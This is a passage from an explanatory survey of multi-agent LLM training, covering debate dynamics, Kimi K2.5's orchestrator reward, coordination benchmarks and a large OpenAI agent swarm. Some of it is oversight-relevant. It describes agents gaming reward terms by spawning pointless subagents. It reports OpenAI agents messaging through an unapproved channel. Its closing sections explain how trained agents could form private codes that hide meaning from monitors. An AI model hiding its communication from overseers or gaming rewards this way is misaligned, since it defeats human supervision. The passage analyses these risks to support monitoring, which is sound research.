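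The group can still become less accurate even if no individual agent does, because voting works best when agents make different mistakes. If five agents are each right 60% of the time independently, a majority is right about 68% of the time. If discussion leads all five to the same answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time, the vote is no more accurate than a single agent.

KAIROS doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because its players are right only a third of the time. If the agent with counts of 6 and 4 hears four of these players and counts every answer, its expected chance of being right falls from 60% to (6 + 4/3)/14, or about 52%. When agents of mixed ability listen to each other, the weaker ones gain and the stronger ones lose. Choi and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of the whole group's belief is still a martingale.

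The model applies to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the model doesn't cover creative writing, where a judge scores quality on a continuous scale and discussion could improve the writing. Choi and colleagues think the model extends to open-ended tasks if similar texts count as the same answer. In their experiment, discussion hardly improved summaries of news articles, but this was a single small test.

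### The assumption that training can break

In the model, an agent counts its partners' answers without judging their reasons, so a sound proof and a confident mistake each add one to the count. Liu and colleagues therefore add a term for the agent's own judgment of the solutions it has read, which they call private critique.

Suppose the agent in the example hears one answer and also adds 2 counts of its own after checking the reasoning. If its judgment were no better than its present belief, 1.2 of these would go to the right answer on average, and its chance of being right would stay at 60%. If it can tell good reasoning from bad and puts 1.6 there, the expected chance becomes

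(6 + 0.6 + 1.6) / 13 = 63.1%

The same advantage in the next round adds only about 2.5 points, because the agent now has 13 counts instead of 10 and each new count matters less. Discussion among agents who judge well should therefore help most at the start. Their answers also become more alike as they read the same solutions, which makes voting less useful. On three of the four mathematics tests, accuracy did rise in the early rounds and then decline.

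Methods other than training can also break the assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift towards the right answer if agents give more weight to confident partners and confidence correlates with correctness. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), one leader revises an answer using the other agents' criticism, so they don't pull its belief towards their own. Both methods need a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and overconfident agents would provide an unreliable one.

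To measure how much a perfect signal of correctness could help, Choi and colleagues fixed an agent's answer as soon as it was right. This raised the Qwen model's average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, but it isn't possible once the agents are in use, because nobody knows the right answer. When they instead told agents to keep answers that matched the majority, or sometimes to adopt the majority's answer, accuracy was higher than in ordinary discussion but lower than with a simple vote. A training environment has the answer key, so it can reward an agent for keeping a right answer without forcing it to.

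### Do the trained models show it?

Liu and colleagues counted the agents' changes after one round of discussion with the 4-billion-parameter model. The figures are per 100 answers, averaged over the four tests.

| Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Self-debate | 2.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

Better judgment should produce this upward drift. Self-debate training increased useful changes and reduced harmful ones, so the agents didn't just become more willing to switch answers. On AIME 2025, however, harmful changes rose from 0.7 to 1.5 per 100 answers.

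On MATH500, the easiest test, the trained agents gained 1.2 right answers per 100 on average, but the accuracy of the group's vote fell from 87.0% to 85.9%. One explanation is that their answers became more alike. Liu and colleagues also describe a problem in which the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k) to 2k + 2. One agent went on, unasked, to identify the coefficient of k and answered 2. After discussion, more agents adopted this answer, with longer explanations. Wrong solutions were much longer than right ones on this test, so they took up more of what every agent read.

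The skill also transferred only weakly outside mathematics. On four tests of common sense, medicine and human preferences, discussion raised the self-debate model's average from 73.6% to 73.8%, but lowered the average of the model trained on the first round alone from 71.9% to 70.7%.

### Twenty-one changes behind a gain of three

Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. After reading other agents' answers, it corrects 12 of its 40 wrong answers and abandons 9 of its 60 right ones.

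| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Wrong at first | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Accuracy on the 100 questions rises from 60% to 63% because the model corrects 12 wrong answers and abandons 9 right ones. Another model could reach the same 63% by correcting 3 answers and abandoning none. The two would probably behave differently with new partners. The first model keeps 85% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, so it could gain a lot from better partners and lose a lot to misleading ones. The second keeps all of its right answers and corrects 7.5% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy would change little with either.

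Some of the 21 changes may have nothing to do with the other agents, because a model can change its answer just by answering again. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites work by Hao and colleagues that separates these spontaneous changes from peer influence. Qian also uses a related check, in which a model reads either a partner's argument or unrelated text of the same length. If the model in the example also corrected 7 answers and abandoned 5 after reading unrelated text, the other agents would account for only 1 point of its net gain.

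Models can say they agree without changing their answers, so stated agreement can't replace these counts. Qian had groups of models discuss opinion questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But in more than 90% of comparisons, a model's last answer was the same as its first.

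### What to reward and what to report

Where a program can check the answer, the reward should depend on whether the model answers correctly after reading the other agents' answers. This rewards both keeping a right answer and correcting a wrong one. A bonus for improvement would have no effect under GRPO if all the attempts start from the same first answer, because it would change every attempt's reward by the same amount.

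Rewarding agreement would be a mistake. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that discussions aimed at consensus filter out useful disagreement and end too early. Rewarding changed answers would encourage needless switching. An extra penalty for abandoning right answers is reasonable where such mistakes are especially harmful, but it can teach a model to ignore other agents' answers, just as a heavy penalty for leaks can teach an office assistant to refuse everyone. If the model in the example lost two points for each of its 9 abandoned right answers and earned one for each of its 12 corrections, it would score 12 − 18 = −6, whereas ignoring everyone would score 0.

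The mix of cases also matters, as it did for the group assistant that learned never to speak. A model can learn never to change its first answer if that answer is nearly always right, or to copy its partners if they nearly always are. The environment should include many cases where only the model is right and many where only a partner is, along with some where all or none of them are. A partner's past accuracy should also vary and should predict whether its next answer is right, which the rapport in KAIROS did not.

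The developer should report the following numbers separately, even though the reward combines some of them:

- accuracy before and after discussion;
- the share of right answers the model abandoned and the share of wrong ones it corrected;
- the same two shares when the model answers again without seeing the others' work;
- the group's accuracy after discussion, compared with a vote on an equal number of independent answers;
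- all of these with unfamiliar partners, including some who are usually wrong.

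## An orchestrator trained to divide work among many agents

A job such as collecting facts about 200 companies can be split so that each agent does a different part, whereas five agents solving the same mathematics problem mostly repeat each other's work. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task in this way, and its subagents carry out the parts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to decide when and how to delegate, and described the method in a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Of the industrial systems covered in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, K2.5 was the only one whose developer had publicly said that it trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

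### How K2.5 delegates

K2.5 can search the web, open pages and run code. As an orchestrator, it also has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a written role, and another that gives a subagent a task. The orchestrator can start many subagents at once, and each sends back a single message when it finishes.

In one of Moonshot's examples, a user has 32 recordings of a video game, more than 40 gigabytes in all, and wants a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator creates 32 subagents, assigns one recording to each and tells them where to save their findings. It then builds the page from the results for the user, who is the only principal.

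### Why only the orchestrator learns

During training, the subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model. Moonshot starts with small subagents, which take less compute to run, and later switches to larger ones. The training formula includes only the orchestrator's words and tool calls. A subagent's message counts as an observation, like a page returned by a search engine.

Freezing the subagents keeps the orchestrator's environment stable, so a way of delegating that worked earlier in training still works later. It also simplifies credit assignment. Suppose ten subagents each look up one figure, nine are right, and the final answer is wrong. If all ten were learning from the shared result, training would discourage the nine good searches along with the bad one. With frozen subagents, training only has to assign credit for the orchestrator's decisions, such as whether it gave clear instructions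 or checked a doubtful figure. A frozen subagent also can't learn to be lazy, as ReMA's reasoner did when its partner's work earned the reward for both.

The orchestrator can still receive credit or blame for a subagent's luck. It may write perfect instructions and fail because one subagent misread a page. This averages out over many attempts, but the orchestrator also learns to work around the weaknesses of the subagents it trains with, and the subagents it works with later may have different weaknesses.

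### The three parts of the reward

An orchestrator that can do everything itself may never try delegating. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. At the start of training, the model is probably better at working alone than at coordinating others, so delegation lowers its reward and it stops experimenting. Moonshot therefore adds two terms to the reward for the result:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

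- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents.
- r_finish rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete.
- r_perf measures whether the final answer is right and how good it is.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training. The second term is included because the first is easy to exploit. An orchestrator can earn r_parallel by starting dozens of subagents without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism.

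Moonshot doesn't publish the weights, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. Suppose both weights start at 0.2, r_parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator delegates, and the orchestrator is still bad at combining other agents' work.

| What the orchestrator does | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Reward at first | Reward with both weights at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
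| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Assigns three useful subtasks, all completed | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Assigns twenty vague subtasks, two completed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

At first, useful delegation earns the highest reward even though it produces worse answers than working alone. If practice raises its r_perf from 0.4 to 0.7, it still earns the highest reward after the extra terms are gone. If the weights on those terms fall too early, working alone earns the most again and the orchestrator may return to it.

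An orchestrator could exploit the completion term by assigning twenty trivial subtasks, such as repeating the question. Every subagent would complete them, and they would earn the same 0.80 as the useful ones. This incentive lasts until the extra terms disappear, after which a pointless subtask earns nothing.

Moonshot's algorithm, like GRPO, learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so even a large bonus can't help if no attempt delegates. (The algorithm subtracts the attempts' average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) Moonshot therefore wrote training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources or reading a large set of documents. The prompts don't tell the model to delegate, but attempts that delegate are more likely to finish within the limit.

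### Counting only the longest branch

That limit counts what Moonshot calls critical steps. The orchestrator works in stages, and in each stage it either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents. The number of critical steps is

the sum over all stages of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the slowest subagent in that stage)

Suppose one agent needs 12 steps in a row to research three companies. An orchestrator could instead spend 2 steps on planning and then start three subagents that work in parallel for 4 steps each. The total work rises from 12 steps to 14, but the critical steps fall from 12 to 2 + 4 = 6. With a limit of 8 critical steps, only the orchestrator's approach finishes.

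An uneven division may save nothing. If one subagent gets 10 steps of work and the other two get 1 each, the count is 2 + 10 = 12. The orchestrator therefore has a reason to split the work and to split it evenly.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* says this measure penalises pointless delegation, but the formula penalises a pointless stage only if it takes extra time. If the orchestrator adds twenty useless subagents to the group above and each stops within 4 steps, the count stays at 6, even though the extra subagents add to the computing bill. A developer who cares about cost as well as speed would need a second limit, on total steps or tokens.

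### Accuracy and time

Moonshot compared the swarm with K2.5 working alone on three benchmarks. BrowseComp requires locating facts that are hard to find on the web. WideSearch requires gathering large collections of facts, which a program scores item by item with F1. The third benchmark, Moonshot's own, covers tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

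| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with subagents | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

Much of the gain on BrowseComp seems to come from avoiding the limit on how much text a model can read at once, in this case 256,000 tokens. A single agent that exceeds the limit fails the task. Each subagent has its own limit and returns only its conclusions, so the orchestrator has much less to read. But a single agent can also stay under the limit by discarding its history when it grows too long, and K2.5 scored 74.9 alone with this simple method. The swarm scored 3.5 points higher, though in a single run of the test, and it also needed fewer critical steps.

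The swarm could also do much more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had up to 15 steps and each subagent had up to 100, so ten subagents could make 1,000 tool calls on one question. Moonshot's main comparisons don't hold total compute equal, so they don't show whether one agent with the same budget would have done as well. They also compare the swarm with a single agent rather than with an orchestrator that Moonshot had only prompted to delegate. The training curves show accuracy and parallelism rising together, but this is weaker evidence that the training caused the gains than a direct comparison would be.

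The evidence that the swarm saves time is stronger. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and its advantage grew with the score required. As the required score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose about fourfold, while the swarm's stayed low. Kimi, Moonshot's product website, gives the same range for critical steps instead of time. The two can differ because opening a long document takes longer than a search. The website also reports that the swarm cut total running time by 80% in internal evaluations, which would make it five times as fast.

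*SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators and found that starting more subagents doesn't necessarily save more time. K2.5 had the highest average number of subagents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Subagents that wait for each other or repeat each other's searches raise the average without shortening the job. One would expect this weakness in a model that had earned a bonus for creating subagents, although the benchmark can't show that the bonus caused it.

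### Later Kimi models, and subagents that learn

Moonshot appears to have kept the method for its next models. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* lists the same three parts of the reward and explains that only the orchestrator learns, comparing it to a coach and the subagents to players. For the later K3 model, Kimi's *Agent Swarm* still names the K2.5 training method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The maximum size has grown from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Neither page gives enough detail to rule out smaller changes, such as different weights.

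*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) challenges K2.5's choice to freeze the subagents during training. Afterwards, the updated model serves as both orchestrator and subagent, so the orchestrator works with subagents that differ from the ones it practised with. The subagents also never learn what makes a report useful to an orchestrator.

The alternative is to train both roles at once, using the same weights with different instructions. The main agent is rewarded for the final result, and each subagent is rewarded for how much its report contributed. If a subagent finds a company's correct revenue but the main agent copies a different figure into the answer, the subagent should still get credit even though the team failed. A misleading report should get no credit, even if the main agent notices the mistake and corrects it.

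This brings back the problem Moonshot avoided, because someone has to measure each report's contribution. If the measure is wrong, the subagents will learn to produce whatever it rewards, such as long reports that look thorough. Joint training should help most when the subagents' work starts out poor or when the orchestrator can't easily use what they return. For a simple search, a competent frozen subagent may be good enough.

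### How well teams coordinate without special training

K2.5's subagents don't have to coordinate with each other, since everything goes through the orchestrator. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case, in which agents have to organise themselves. The benchmark has 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, each for 3 to 20 agents with different skills. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns these into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. Every agent takes one action per round, up to a limit of 25 to 55 rounds, and learns what the others are doing only from what it sees nearby and from chat messages. A program checks the result.

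The researchers compared four fairly small models without training any of them for the game. Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.0%, while GPT-5 Mini managed 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B only 20.0%. The teams did best at survival tasks and worst at tasks that required close coordination, construction or trade.

Shu and colleagues also measured what share of each team's actions contributed to its success. A language model starts from the action that completed the task and works backwards, marking every earlier action that made a marked one possible. In one task, a lumberjack gives logs to two teammates, who need them for crafting, so both gifts count. In that game, 12 of the 27 actions contributed, giving a score of 0.44. A person checked 84 of these judgments and agreed with the model on 69.

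Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.320, but that includes failed tasks, which score zero by definition, even if the team missed only the last step. Shu and colleagues' conclusion that less than a third of its actions helped therefore overstates the waste. Gemini's teams averaged 0.609 on the tasks they completed. About half the tasks failed, which accounts for almost all of the difference between the two averages. The average for completed tasks is more useful for comparing how efficiently teams work, and by that measure Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than Gemini, at 0.653.

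To find out what communication contributes, the team changed the set-up for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team with a plan written by people, no messages | 17.6% |
| Team without messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and equipment | 28.6% |
| Team that can chat | 52.0% |
| Team in which one agent reads every message and coordinates | 60.0% |

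Letting the agents chat more than doubled the success rate. The smaller differences are less certain. Most of these results probably come from fewer than 100 tasks, because a single run of 100 can't produce a figure such as 22.9%, which is 8 out of 35. If the set had 35 tasks, the ordinary team's 54.3% would be 19 tasks and the coordinator's 60.0% would be 21. The written plan's apparent harm would also be a difference of about two tasks. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents that can't talk get stuck when a fixed plan goes wrong, which is plausible but needs more evidence.

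The single agent may have scored low because it had fewer actions, not because a team thinks better. If it had one action per round, like each team member, a team of ten had ten times as many. By contrast, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested 13 language models in teams of identical copies in another survival game and found that the need to coordinate lowered performance compared with a single-agent version.

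GPT-5 Mini's teams sent an average of 44 messages per task, four times as many as Gemini's, but completed fewer tasks. In the tasks they failed, they spent 26% of their actions on chat. DeepSeek's teams sent the fewest messages and, on average, didn't send the first until round 5. Gemini's faulty messages were most often out of date or redundant, such as asking whether a teammate had the sticks for a staff that the teammate had already made. A reward for sending messages would encourage more useless messages, just as a reward for creating subagents encourages pointless subagents.

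Stronger models can waste effort too. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. After zombies killed many of them on the first night, the agents became cautious and bureaucratic. Four of them took 11 minutes to decide which one would be in charge of fertilising one block of wheat with one piece of bone meal. This was one informal trial, but an orchestrator with a limit on critical steps would have had a reason to end the discussion sooner.

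### Ten thousand agents and a mathematical proof

The largest swarm publicly described so far belongs to OpenAI. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. They produced a proof that a fluid initially at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds within a finite time.

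The agents ran on an unreleased model and worked in groups whose members could message each other. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

People made some of the decisions that an orchestrator would make. OpenAI's researchers asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. After about 100 agents solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group or with agents that couldn't communicate, so the result doesn't show how much the 10,000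 agents gained from working together.

The proof also calls for some caution because, in October, there still appeared to be no published independent verification. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Smithsonian magazine attributed this verification to the company, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as solved. A Lean check is strong evidence that the steps are valid, but mathematicians also have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

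OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether it trained these agents together. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. He said OpenAI gives the models tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together, and he called this training very difficult. He hasn't published the reward, so it isn't known how OpenAI divides credit among the agents or whether it freezes some of them during training.

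In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. Understanding AI links the agents' teamwork to the training Brown described, and Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* calls multi-agent training the likely cause. No experiment has tested these commentators' explanations.

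### Messages that people can't read

If a reward depends only on the team's result, agents are rewarded for messages that help the receiving agent, whether or not a person could understand them. Agents that learn together can therefore develop a private code, much as cooking agents trained in self-play settle on one side of the aisle.

Suppose an agent can send a teammate either 60 tokens of plain English or a 5-token code, and the reward is 1 for success minus 0.001 per token. If the teammate understands both and the team then succeeds 80% of the time, the average reward is 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74 with English and 0.795 with the code, so training favours the code. Without the per-token penalty, the average rewards are equal. The agents can still drift away from English by chance, because the reward gives them no reason to return to it.

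If the partner is frozen and has never seen the code, and the team succeeds only 20% of the time, the code earns 0.195, far less than English. Freezing K2.5's subagents therefore requires the orchestrator to give its instructions in language that an ordinary model understands, a benefit that Moonshot doesn't list among its reasons. The protection against private codes isn't complete, because an odd phrase may happen to work well on one particular model. It weakens further if the subagents learn alongside the orchestrator, as in *From Delegation to Coordination*, because they can adapt to such phrases.

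An open training example from ModelScope, a platform for sharing AI models, mixes partners that learn with partners that stay fixed. The training procedure takes about 70 lines of code, so other researchers can adapt it easily. Nine agents play Werewolf, as in the OMAR experiments. The three werewolves and the Seer share a 7-billion-parameter model that learns during the games, while the other five players use a fixed model with 235 billion parameters. The werewolves have to persuade players that don't learn, which gives them a reason to speak plainly in public. If they can also confer among themselves, they don't have that reason to speak plainly there, because all three share the weights being trained.

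OMAR's small models wrote nonsense when they were rewarded only for the outcome. This supports part of the argument about private codes, that rewarding only the outcome may not keep agents' messages readable. But the experiment doesn't show that the agents understood messages that people couldn't.

A developer can add a penalty for messages that a separate frozen model can't explain or use, much like OMAR's check by GPT-5. Such a check catches gibberish more easily than ordinary words with a changed meaning. If two agents have learned that "please double-check the source" means "ignore the last instruction", the message passes. A developer can look for this by replacing a message with a paraphrase and seeing whether the receiver behaves differently. The receiver should behave the same way if only the plain meaning matters.

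Even clear messages are of limited use for supervision when there are too many to read. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's project would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Other models would have to do most of the reading, and people could check only a sample.
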